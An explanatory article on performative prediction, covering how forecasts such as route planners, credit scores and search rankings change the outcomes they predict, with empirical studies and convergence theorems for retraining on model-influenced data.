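# When an AI's predictions change the world they are trained to predict

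## How a prediction can change what it predicts

A performative prediction changes the outcome, or the data, it is about. For example, when a concert ends and an accident has half blocked the main road, a navigation app may correctly predict that a small country road is the fastest way home. If a few thousand drivers then follow the prediction, they fill the country road and make the prediction wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a research survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), uses this as one of its guiding examples. It traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance is a sentence that does something instead of describing something, such as making a promise by saying "I promise".

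The same thing can happen with any AI advisor, meaning a system whose predictions or recommendations people act on, such as a route planner, a medical risk score or a chatbot. By contrast, a forecast of tomorrow's rain doesn't affect whether it rains.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), by the sociologist Robert Merton, gives the best-known account of a prediction that makes itself true. It tells a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, depositors queue to take their money out, the queue frightens other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as one that starts out false and sets off behaviour that makes it true. Afterwards, the people who spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that they were right. Merton thought this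 happens only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit.

In a footnote, Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", one that changes behaviour so that it fails to come true. Most writers now call such predictions self-defeating or self-negating. The country road is an example. Recommendations on a video site tend to be self-fulfilling, because the site displays a video prominently when it predicts that a visitor will like it, which makes a click more likely.

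A prediction's effect depends a lot on whether people want to do what others are doing. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) distinguishes two types of people: "trackers", who act as they expect others to act, and "hermits", who do the opposite. In its model, bank depositors are trackers, who make expectations self-fulfilling, and drivers avoiding a jam are hermits, who make them self-defeating.

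Self-defeating predictions can be useful. Some school districts in the United States predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then spend money on helping them. If the help works, the students graduate as the district intended, and the prediction turns out wrong.

It is hard to tell a self-fulfilling prediction from an ordinary good one. Suppose a teacher believes that a student is gifted, teaches that student with more care, and sees excellent results. The teacher's belief may have produced the results, but teacher and student will both assume that the student was gifted. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes this misunderstanding part of the definition and proposes a counterfactual test: would the student have done worse if the teacher had believed the student to be mediocre? If so, the belief contributed to the results. It is hard to judge an AI advisor by its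 record for the same reason, since a high hit rate can come from foresight or from influence.

### Models, loss and retraining

Some terms from machine learning make the problem precise. The example used here, a bank that predicts who will default on a loan, comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that started this field when it first appeared in 2020.

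The bank's *model* is a formula that takes facts about an applicant, called *features*, and returns a predicted risk of default. The formula's adjustable numbers are its *parameters*, which researchers write together as θ. A *loss* is a score for how wrong a prediction was. With squared error, a common choice, a predicted risk of 0.3 has a loss of 0.49 if the applicant defaults (the square of 1 − 0.3) and 0.09 if the applicant repays. *Training* means searching for the θ with the lowest average loss on past data, and *retraining* means repeating the search when newer data arrive.

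Ordinary training assumes that the process generating the data stays the same whichever model is in use. A bank's model for predicting loan defaults breaks this assumption in two ways. Applicants with a high predicted risk get a high interest rate, which makes them more likely to default, so the prediction affects the outcome. Applicants may also work out which habits lower their predicted risk and change how they pay their bills, which changes the model's input data. The bank's engineers see a model that keeps going out of date. They will probably retrain it, and the new model will then change the data again.

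A model is *calibrated* if the events to which it gives probability p happen a share p of the time. For example, of all applicants with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% default. A calibrated model can still be useless for telling one applicant from another. If a tenth of all borrowers default, a model that gives every applicant a risk of 10% is calibrated. Calibration also doesn't show why the 30% defaulted, and the bank's own interest rates may be part of the reason.

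An *equilibrium* is a state that reproduces itself, because each part of the system is already adjusted to the others. A forecast is in equilibrium with its audience when people's reaction to it brings about exactly what it forecast. The result can be good or bad for them. In Merton's example, depositors who expected their bank to fail withdrew their money, which made it fail.

### Whether a public forecast can come true

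Economists debated this problem long before anyone trained a model. In a 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, held that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the result. Allowing for the reaction doesn't seem to help, since the corrected forecast provokes its own reaction, which requires another correction, and so on without end.

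In 1954, Herbert Simon addressed this problem for election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani addressed it for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*. They distinguished a private prediction, which changes nothing because nobody hears it, from a public one. Instead of repeatedly revising a forecast to account for the reaction, they looked for one that would still be true after people reacted. If R is the rule that turns a published forecast into an outcome, a correct public forecast is a number p for which R(p) = p, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

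An invented election shows how this works. Suppose that publishing a forecast share p for a candidate leads to an actual share of

0.52 + 0.2(p − 0.5).

If the pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 52%. If the pollster publishes 60%, some voters join the apparent winner and the candidate gets 54%, which is more than before but well short of the forecast. To find the forecast that comes true, set the outcome equal to p:

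p = 0.52 + 0.2(p − 0.5), so 0.8p = 0.42, so p = 0.525.

Only a forecast of 52.5% comes true. If voters rally to the underdog instead, so that 0.2 becomes −0.2, the forecast that comes true is about 51.7%.

Simon's argument also covers rules far more irregular than a straight line. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in another survey, *Performative Prediction*, explain why by drawing a curve in a square. The forecast runs along the bottom of the square and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, and the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve shows the outcome that each forecast produces. If it can be drawn from the left edge to the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, it must touch the diagonal, and any point where it does is a forecast that comes true. This is the intermediate value theorem when the forecast is a single number, but the proof for several numbers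 at once needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Drawing the curve "without lifting the pencil" requires continuity, meaning that a small change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. Without continuity, there may be no accurate forecast. Suppose a candidate's supporters stay at home whenever the forecast is 50% or more, which leaves the candidate with 45% of the vote, and turn out in force whenever it is lower, which brings 55%. Every forecast of 50% or more is then too high and every lower forecast is too low, because the curve jumps over the diagonal at 50%.

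In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that this invalidates Simon's argument altogether, because people make discrete choices and Brouwer's theorem does not apply to those. He is strictly right, since nobody casts half a vote, but in an electorate of a million, one voter changes the share by only a millionth. If voters react at many different levels of the forecast, the outcome changes in tiny steps, and some forecast will be accurate to within one step. The objection matters when many voters react at the same threshold, as in the example just given.

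*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that, in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, even where behaviour is smooth, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) nevertheless maintained that most self-defeating predictions of social events have at least one correct version.

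Even when a correct forecast exists, it can be hard to find. The pollster above could solve for 52.5% only because the example gave the rule for how voters react. Real forecasters would have to know how people react, including how much people will believe them, and Palacio-Vera points out that they may never learn this. If voters in the example are half as responsive as the pollster thinks, so that 0.2 should be 0.1, the right forecast is about 52.2%. A published forecast of 52.5% would then be wrong, though only slightly, because the reaction is weak.

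*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find calibrated predictions without knowing in advance how outcomes respond to them, as long as it can publish predictions and observe what follows. The proof doesn't require outcomes to change continuously with the prediction, because the predictions may be random. In the example of the candidate whose supporters react at 50%, a forecaster who publishes 49.9% half the time and 50% the other half will see an average result of 50%, almost exactly the average forecast, though each forecast misses by about five points. This doesn't help with a single election, but for an advisor that makes millions of predictions, matching on average is closer to what calibration requires.

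A correct forecast can still be a bad one. In Merton's example of a bank, "the bank will fail" and "the bank will survive" would each come true if depositors believed it. Both forecasts would then score equally well for accuracy, although people lose their savings if the bank fails.

### The framework of 2020

Perdomo and colleagues brought this old problem into machine learning. They replace the single forecast for a whole economy with a model that makes a separate prediction for each person. People may respond by changing their features as well as their outcomes. The framework depends on four definitions.

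The *distribution map* gives, for a model with parameters θ, the probability distribution D(θ) of the data the world produces once that model is in use. Each data point pairs features with an outcome, such as an applicant's details and whether they repaid. The map plays the same role as R in the election example. If nobody reacts to the model, D(θ) is the same for every θ, which is the special case of ordinary machine learning. The basic version has no memory, so the same model must produce the same distribution of data whenever it is used. This is a simplification, since drivers sent down a jammed country road three times may stop following the directions. Later researchers have extended the framework to cover such cases.

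The other three definitions use Risk(θ, D(φ)) to mean the average loss of model θ on the data that arise while model φ is in use. The two models can differ, as when a developer tests a new model on data collected under the old one.

*Performative risk* is a model's average loss on the data that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters appear twice. Changing θ changes the predictions, and it also changes the data on which those predictions are scored.

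A *stable point* is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it fits best the data its own use produces. In symbols, θₛ is stable if

θₛ is the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θₛ)).

Here the data stay fixed at D(θₛ) during the search over all candidate models. Retraining may never settle, but if it does, it settles at such a point.

A *performative optimum* is the model with the lowest performative risk:

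θₒ is the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)).

In this search the data change along with the model, so each candidate has to face the world that it would itself create.

By definition, the optimum never has a higher performative risk than a stable point. In the election the two coincide, because a forecast of 52.5% has no error and no loss can be lower than zero. Models of individual people always have some error, because people's behavior is partly random and the formulas are too simple. The size of that error can depend on which data the model brings about, so the stable point and the optimum are generally different models.

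A stable point is also easier for a developer to recognize than the optimum. The developer can collect data while the model is in use, train a new model on those data, and see whether the new model does any better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, since the data that come back never contradict the model. No such check exists for the optimum, because data gathered under one model do not, in general, show how a different model would perform once people have reacted to it.

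The word "optimum" is misleading, at least when the loss measures only prediction error, as in the examples above. Such a loss ignores welfare, meaning how well the affected people fare. A bank could reach its performative optimum with a model that drives borrowers into default, so long as it predicts the defaults well.

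## Measuring how strongly predictions move outcomes

Anyone who builds or evaluates an AI advisor first needs to know whether its predictions change outcomes, and by how much. Predictions can affect outcomes in several ways, and a test that detects one can miss another.

### Routes of influence

A prediction can change the outcome itself, as the bank's interest rates do. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a medical example. Doctors who see a high predicted risk of death may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted.

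People can also change their features, like the loan applicants who pay their bills differently, which researchers call strategic behaviour. If a hospital arranges extra follow-up care for patients who seem likely to return, a patient who wants that care may exaggerate symptoms before leaving. The patient's health has not changed, but the recorded symptoms now reflect it less accurately.

Past predictions can also have lasting effects that a week-long test will miss. A borrower who defaults on an expensive loan still has that default on record at the next application, so today's data depend partly on a model that the bank may have replaced years ago.

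A model can also distort the records without changing anyone's behaviour. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its repayment data leave out everyone it turned down.

The remedy depends on how the prediction affects the outcome. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank might account for the effect of its interest rates by predicting the risk of default at each rate. They consider it harder to deal with customers who change their features.

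### Why ordinary records are not enough

Suppose a bank starts using a new model and the default rate rises from 10% to 13%. The interest rates the bank set with the model may have caused the rise, or a large local employer may have closed. The bank's records would look the same in both cases.

Comparing borrowers doesn't isolate the prediction's effect on defaults. Borrowers with a high predicted risk pay more interest and default more often, but they would probably have defaulted more often anyway, which is why their predicted risk was high. The model also calculates its prediction from the features, so borrowers with identical features always get the same prediction. The records therefore never show how those borrowers would have behaved after a different prediction.

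*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that recorded predictions are not, in general, enough to identify their effect on outcomes, and gives conditions under which they are. One condition relies on predictions that come in steps. For example, a bank might charge 6% interest below a predicted risk of 20% and 9% above it. Applicants at 19.9% and 20.1% are nearly alike but pay very different rates, so a jump in defaults at the boundary is probably due to the rate. This comparison measures the effect only for applicants near the boundary.

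A more direct solution is to randomly vary what people see, or to exclude a randomly chosen group from the model's influence. Fybish and Susnjak point out that such a hold-out group is ethically problematic in medicine because excluded patients may miss care that would have helped them.

### Performative power and a test on web search

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Let z(u) be the data on person u now, and z_f(u) the data on the same person if the firm took action f instead, such as switching to a different model. Performative power is then

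P = the maximum, over all actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where "dist" is a measure of how different two records are and E is the expected value. The investigator has to choose the people, the data, the distance and the set of possible actions. For a video site, the data might be the minutes per day that a viewer spends on one genre. If a new ranking made half the viewers watch 10 minutes more and the other half 10 minutes less, average viewing would stay the same, but performative power would be at least 10 minutes.

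Because the definition takes the maximum, the effect of any single action gives a lower bound on performative power, so one good experiment can show that a firm has a substantial amount of it. The sensitivity ε of Perdomo and colleagues limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model, and it helps determine whether retraining settles. It is harder to use than performative power because the limit has to hold for every pair of models.

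A developer who finds almost no performative power can train as usual. Hardt and colleagues prove that a model trained in the ordinary way on existing data has a performative risk at most 4LP above that of the performative optimum, where P is performative power and L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. Suppose that no model the bank could use would change repayment for more than one borrower in 100, and that nobody changes their features. P is then at most 0.01 and, with squared error, L is 1, so ordinary training comes within 0.04 of the optimum. This guarantee is loose, because if a tenth of borrowers default, predicting a 10% risk for everyone has an average loss of only 0.09. It tightens as P falls.

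Hardt and colleagues also studied a theoretical market in which people change their features only when they benefit from doing so. In this market, a firm has no power over people who have an equally good alternative, and competition between just two firms can reduce the power of both to zero. This result assumes that people always notice and take the better offer, and that a firm changes its model alone. If all the firms acted together, for example because they had the same owners, their power would add up.

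In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured performative power in web search without the search companies' cooperation. Their browser extension rearranged the results page before the user saw it. For each Google search, it chose at random between leaving the page alone and making one of six changes, such as swapping the first two results or hiding the advertisements. The rearranging took about 40 milliseconds, too quick for users to notice, and repeating a search brought back the same arrangement. Over five months from September 2023, 85 participants produced 56,971 clicks, about 99% of them on Google and the rest on Bing. The researchers discarded each participant's first four days, in case people behaved differently while still conscious of the study.

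Moving Google's first result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44% (the paper's introduction gives 42%). Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points. The loss reached 66% when second place on a page with advertisements and shopping boxes was compared to first place on a page without them. This last figure is less certain than the others because it comes from searches that normally show a shopping box, which make up only 3.2% of the data.

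In every arrangement, the first result got the most clicks on average. Clicks alone would therefore support whichever ranking the search engine used, much as data collected at a stable point never contradict the model. But relevance also mattered, since Google's own first choice got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there.

The researchers recruited participants by contacting them personally, so the exact numbers may not hold for the public. However, the European Commission had reported a similar loss for a two-place drop in the United Kingdom, in its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. The researchers also assumed that rearranging a page did not affect the user's later searches. This is plausible for small changes, but it means the results don't show what would happen if users came to distrust the ranking.

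To find how much of a website's total traffic a search engine can redirect, an investigator also has to know how much of that traffic comes from search. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 80% of a shopping site's visitors come from Google and 70% of those arrive while the site is in the top two results. If a change in arrangement costs the site about 53% of those clicks, Google can redirect

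0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53 ≈ 30%

of its traffic.

### Home prices and Zillow's estimates

Researchers who can't run an experiment can sometimes use a sudden change in the system instead. The American property website Zillow publishes value estimates, called Zestimates, for about 104 million homes. Sellers may base their prices on these estimates, but a high estimate and a high price can also have a common cause, such as a neighbourhood becoming fashionable.

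Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, used three updates that Zillow made to its algorithm in 2019 to isolate the effect of its home value estimates. Each update abruptly changed the estimates for most homes, although the homes themselves had not changed. They collected data every two weeks on about 800,000 properties in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, and used only the part of each estimate that was predictable from the home's recorded characteristics and the version of the algorithm. This isolates the effect of the estimate as long as buyers and sellers did not happen to change how they valued those characteristics in the same way and at the same time as the algorithm did.

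A 1% higher estimate before listing raised the asking price by 0.733%. The effect was 0.579% in data from about a month on either side of each update, where the assumption is safest. Buyers reacted much less, with a 1% higher estimate raising the sale price by 0.081% at a given asking price. For a home worth $500,000, an estimate that is $10,000 too high would add about $7,300 to the asking price, using the 0.733% figure, but only about $800 to the sale price beyond any increase due to the higher asking price.

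Zillow then uses asking and sale prices to update its estimates for that home and similar ones, which completes a loop. Simulations by Fu and colleagues suggest that errors in this loop die out, although the researchers also cite earlier theoretical work in which the estimates become self-fulfilling. Errors shrink in the simulations because each step passes on only part of the error and because Zillow averages over many comparable homes. If each round passed on 70% of an error, for instance, only 17% would remain after five rounds. Similarly, real price gaps that opened between neighbourhoods when the United States declared a COVID-19 emergency in March 2020 faded within a few months.

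A prediction that influences prices can still help buyers and sellers. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market* finds that the estimates benefit both on average, mainly because sellers who are less uncertain about a home's value can wait for a buyer who really wants it.

### Detecting influence in a stream of data

A lender or a spam filter handles cases one after another, and the mix of cases can change for many reasons. Engineers call such changes *concept drift*. Standard software can detect drift but can't tell whether the model caused it. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, designed a test for drift that the model itself causes, called CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection. A lender could apply it as follows:

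1. Ignore the model and decide by a fixed pattern. Divide applicants into bands by a feature such as income, then approve one band and refuse the next. After a set number of applications, 1,000 by default, swap the decisions.
2. Within each of these periods, compare the first 100 cases with the last 100 to see how the mix has changed. Record the changes separately for cases where the imposed prediction was right and cases where it was wrong.
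3. At the end, use a statistical test to check whether the two sets of changes differ by more than chance would explain.

Swapping approvals between bands separates the lender's influence from outside events. If a recession brings in more low-income applicants, they keep applying whether or not the lender is currently approving them. If word of easy approval brings them in, the increase shifts to whichever band the lender is approving.

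Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, in which each prediction of a certain kind made similar cases slightly more or less common. The table shows how often the method indicated influence in two versions of the simulation.

| Strength of influence | Self-defeating predictions | Self-fulfilling predictions, one class affected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
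| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The method reliably detected strong influence but could not distinguish the weakest level from none. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs across the experiments. The researchers consider this rate low, but they had set the statistical threshold at 1%, so a positive result is weaker evidence than that threshold suggests.

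Detection became less reliable when the researchers let an ordinary model handle some of the cases, because that model soon brought the stream to a stable state that left nothing to detect. A developer should therefore run the test early.

ADWIN, a standard detector that monitors the data, was better than the new method at finding influence when it worked alongside a model that caused drift, but it can't separate that drift from outside changes. Another standard detector, DDM, checks for rising error and found nothing, because the self-fulfilling predictions could make the model more accurate.

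The researchers had no real data in which the influence of predictions was known, so they added artificial influence to three existing datasets. The method worked well on loans and water quality but failed on credit-card fraud, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. In all these tests, influence changed which cases arrived, so none covered a prediction that changes the outcome for the same person, as a high interest rate can. The method also requires making wrong decisions on purpose, which may be acceptable for video recommendations but hardly for medical care.

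### Ranking systems by strength and impact

Fybish and Susnjak's matrix is a quicker way to decide how much attention a system needs. It rates the system low, medium or high on two scales. *Strength* is how much using the model changes the data, and *impact* is how serious the consequences of that change are. Predicting earthquake aftershocks is low on both, and credit scoring is high on both. Computer-controlled characters in a video game are high in strength, because they and the player constantly react to each other, but low in impact. A model that advises judges on bail has medium strength, because the judge makes the decision, and high impact, because people may lose their liberty.

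The paper recommends ordinary monitoring for systems with low strength and low or medium impact. It considers automatic retraining safe for systems with low impact and medium or high strength, and it calls for human governance of all high-impact systems. These written rules don't cover systems with medium impact and medium or high strength, such as online shopping recommendations and surge pricing for taxis, although the paper suggests algorithms for managing both.

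The matrix has no numerical thresholds, and Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that placing a system in it is subjective. Their definition of impact is also hard to apply. Impact is meant to include only harm or benefit that comes from the model's influence, so they rate a hurricane forecast, which doesn't move the storm, as negligible. But a forecast of hurricane deaths would change its own outcome if people evacuated, so the rating depends on what the model predicts. They also rate the impact of retail stock forecasting as medium because wrong forecasts lead to spoiled goods or lost sales, even though these losses come from the model's errors and not its influence.

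Measurements can help with the strength scale, but someone still has to decide whether a search engine that can take away 44% of a website's clicks has medium or high strength, and how much the loss matters to the website's owner and to the people searching.

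## Retraining a model on data it has influenced

Perdomo and colleagues studied an idealized version of the loop in which a developer retrains a model and the new model changes the data again. They call it *repeated risk minimization*:

1. Put a model with parameters θ into use and wait until people have reacted to it.
2. Collect data from D(θ), the distribution that this model produces.
3. Find the model with the lowest average loss on those data, put it into use, and return to step 2 once people have reacted.

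In symbols, θ(next) is the θ that minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ(now))). The developer treats the data as fixed during step 3, even though the new model will change them. The idealized version also assumes that data are unlimited and that training always finds the best fit.

### An example with two roads

Suppose a navigation app predicts d, the number of minutes by which road A beats road B. Drivers split evenly when d is 0, and each extra minute of predicted advantage sends a further share k of them to road A:

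share on A = 0.5 + k·d, but never below 0 or above 1.

Road A slows down as it fills, so its true advantage in minutes is

30 − 40 × share on A.

An empty road A is 30 minutes faster than road B, and a road A with all the traffic is 10 minutes slower. After each round, the app retrains by adopting the advantage it has just measured as its new prediction. As long as both roads have some traffic, this gives

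d(next) = 10 − 40k·d.

The table shows the predictions for three values of k, starting from 0.

| Share of drivers who switch per minute | Successive predictions, in minutes |
|---|---|
| k = 0.01 | 0, 10, 6, 7.6, 6.96, 7.22, … |
| k = 0.025 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, … |
| k = 0.05 | 0, 10, −10, 30, −10, 30, … |

With k = 0.01, the predictions settle near 7.14, where the forecast matches the outcome. With k = 0.05, they keep alternating between −10 and 30. The app predicts that A will be 30 minutes faster, so everyone takes A, and it turns out 10 minutes slower. The app then predicts that A will be 10 minutes slower, so everyone takes B, and A, now empty, is 30 minutes faster again.

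The two cases differ in how much of an error carries over to the next round. Overestimating A's advantage by one minute lowers the true advantage by 40k minutes, so errors shrink if k is below 0.025 and grow if it is above. The drop is 0.4 minutes when k = 0.01, so errors die out, and 2 minutes when k = 0.05, so errors double each round until one road has all the traffic.

A correct forecast exists even with k = 0.05. If the app predicted 3.33 minutes, two thirds of drivers would take A and the prediction would come true. But retraining never reaches that prediction if it starts at 0.

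### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues covers models with any number of parameters. It has three conditions.

*Strong convexity* means that the loss, plotted against the parameters, curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)x², for some positive number γ. The larger γ is, the more sharply the loss curves and the less its lowest point moves when the data shift.

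*Smoothness* means that the slope of this bowl changes by at most β when a data point moves by one unit.

*Sensitivity* limits how strongly people react to a change in the model. If two models differ by one unit in their parameters, the data distributions they produce may differ by at most ε. Perdomo and colleagues measure this difference by the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a heap of earth, this is the smallest average distance someone would have to move the earth to turn one heap into the other.

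Let G(θ) be the model that comes out of retraining on the data that θ produced. Under these conditions, for any two models θ and φ,

distance between G(θ) and G(φ) ≤ (εβ/γ) × distance between θ and φ.

The proof follows one change through the loop. Suppose θ and φ are a distance r apart.

1. By sensitivity, their data are at most εr apart.
2. On the data from θ, the average loss has a slope of zero at its lowest point, G(θ). On the data from φ, the slope at that same point may no longer be zero, but by smoothness it is at most βεr.
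3. By strong convexity, the slope grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the lowest point. A point with a slope of at most βεr is therefore within βεr/γ of the new lowest point, G(φ).

If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1 and every retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a stable point. There can be only one, because retraining would bring two stable points closer together, but by definition it leaves each of them unchanged. From any starting model, each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

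In the two-road example with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 40k, so the theorem guarantees convergence for k below 0.025, the same value at which the swings begin.

Retraining can be slow even under the limit. The app's prediction comes within a minute of the stable point after three rounds when k = 0.01, but takes 16 rounds when k = 0.0225. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that the theorem's rate can't be improved without further assumptions, because retraining is that slow in some cases.

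With limited data, Perdomo and colleagues show only that retraining ends up near the stable point, and their proof requires ε to be below half the original limit. The amount of data required also grows very fast with the number of features. For ten features and an outcome, halving the permitted error multiplies the data needed in each round by about 2,000. Later researchers obtained much lower data requirements for methods that adjust the parameters slightly with each new data point.

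### How retraining can fail

If people's reaction to a prediction jumps suddenly, there may be no stable point, as in the election where supporters reacted at 50%. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a single prediction θ between 0 and 1, where the outcome is 1 if θ is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. For instance, a school might give a student decisive help whenever the predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. If the model predicts 0, the student gets help and graduates, so retraining gives 1. The student then gets no help and drops out, so retraining gives 0 again, and the predictions alternate forever. No value of ε satisfies the sensitivity condition, because a tiny change in θ around 0.5 can switch the outcome from 1 to 0.

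Without strong convexity, retraining may also fail to settle, even when people hardly react to the predictions. Suppose θ can lie between −1 and 1, the loss is y·θ, and the outcome y is ε·θ. For a given y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so the best θ is at one end of the range. If y is slightly positive, the best θ is −1. That makes y slightly negative, and the best θ is then 1. Retraining swings between the two ends for any positive ε, however small.

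Retraining can still work when the theorem's condition isn't met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 real credit records, in which applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small and failed to settle when it was large. Of the values they tried, only ε = 0.01 met the theorem's condition, so retraining also worked somewhat beyond it.

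Jumps are a more practical worry, because people often act on cutoffs. A doctor may treat everyone whose predicted risk is above some level. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) say that public schools in Wisconsin help students who score below a cutoff, and that the chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. As with voters, cutoffs matter less if they vary between doctors or schools.

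### Neural networks

The theorem excludes most modern models. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters, since very different parameters can give the same predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) instead uses strong convexity in the predictions, which squared error satisfies for any model. It also assumes that people react to a model's predictions rather than to its parameters, which is more realistic because borrowers and drivers never see the parameters.

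Mofakhami and colleagues' theorem guarantees that retraining converges if the data change little enough when the predictions change. But it needs a stricter measure of how much the data change, under which any kind of case that can occur under one model must be possible under every other. The theorem therefore doesn't apply if every applicant shifts their income figure by an amount that depends on the model. It can apply if rejected applicants replace some of their features with those of a randomly chosen person, as in the researchers' simulation of loan applications.

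For networks that can't represent every blend of their possible predictions, the theorem shows only that retraining gets close to a stable point. It also assumes that each retraining finds the best possible network, which ordinary neural network training isn't guaranteed to do.

### Beyond the limit

When influence is too strong for the theorem but still changes smoothly, a stable point generally exists, like the one at 3.33 minutes in the two-road example, and a better search method might find it. This is easy with only one parameter. The app could raise its prediction whenever road A did better than predicted and lower it whenever A did worse, using smaller and smaller steps.

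Finding a stable point can be impractical when a model has many parameters. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable point to a matching precision is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that any efficient method exists for that problem. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift in proportion to the parameters. It concerns the worst case, so finding a stable point may still be practical for a particular system.

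A developer might instead try to satisfy the theorem's condition by adding a penalty for large parameters to the loss. This is called *regularization*, and it increases γ and so lowers εβ/γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that it can also destroy the equilibrium the developer wanted. In the two-road example with k = 0.05, adding a penalty of 1.5d² to the squared error makes retraining settle, but the app then predicts an advantage of 2.2 minutes every day when the true advantage is 5.6.

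### Using older data

A gentler remedy is to adjust the model less in response to the latest data. If the app with k = 0.05 moves only halfway from its old prediction to each new measurement, its predictions are 0, 5, 2.5, 3.75, 3.125 and so on, converging to about 3.33.

Khorsandi and colleagues studied retraining on a mixture of old and new datasets. In the setting of Mofakhami and colleagues, they proved that averaging the last two datasets raises the limit on the shrinking factor from 1 to about 1.155. The gain can be larger in particular cases. In the two-road example, averaging works for any k below 0.05, twice the limit without averaging. With k = 0.03, retraining on the latest data ends in swings between −10 and 22. Averaging the last two measurements gives 0, 10, 4, 1.6, 6.6, 5.1 and eventually settles near 4.5.

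They also tested the idea in a credit-scoring simulation, again with real records and invented reactions. They measured how much a model's loss changed after applicants reacted to the model. Using two datasets instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds. Longer histories reduced it further, but by less and less, while memory and computing time grew in proportion to the length of the history.

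Khorsandi and colleagues proved that, under the original conditions of Perdomo and colleagues, no weighting of past datasets can guarantee a shrinking factor better than half of εβ/γ. Averaging over old data works best for self-defeating predictions, because their errors alternate in direction and cancel out. If a prediction is so strongly self-fulfilling that each overestimate raises the outcome by even more, averaging will only slow the growth of the error.

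Farina and Perdomo took the idea furthest by retraining on all past data. In the school example, this makes each prediction the average of all earlier outcomes. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and so on, approaching 1/2 instead of alternating forever.

Since no single stable model exists in that example, Farina and Perdomo use a broader definition of stability. The developer keeps all the models from past rounds and picks one at random for each prediction. This mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. They prove that the mixture approaches stability however people react, even if their reactions change abruptly, as long as the learning method has *no regret*, meaning that over time its average loss is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data has this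 property when the loss is strongly convex, and so do several other common methods. The result extends Perdomo's 2025 work on calibration to models that change people's features as well as their outcomes.

The price is that two identical loan applicants may get different predictions by chance, which a bank might find hard to defend.

Reaching a good mixture can also take many models, each of which has to be deployed. A large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cuts the required number of models to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. This helps most when the model is small and the desired precision is high. For a neural network with millions of parameters, the method would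 still require millions of models.

The same paper shows that if εβ/γ, the ratio in the original theorem, is at most 1, averaging the parameters of all the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can oscillate forever.

### Outside changes, memory and competing models

Real data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) splits the data into a part that responds to the model and a share α that doesn't. The unresponsive share steadies retraining by multiplying the shrinking factor by 1 − α. If 60% of the data don't respond, a factor of 2 falls to 0.8, and retraining converges because the factor is below 1.

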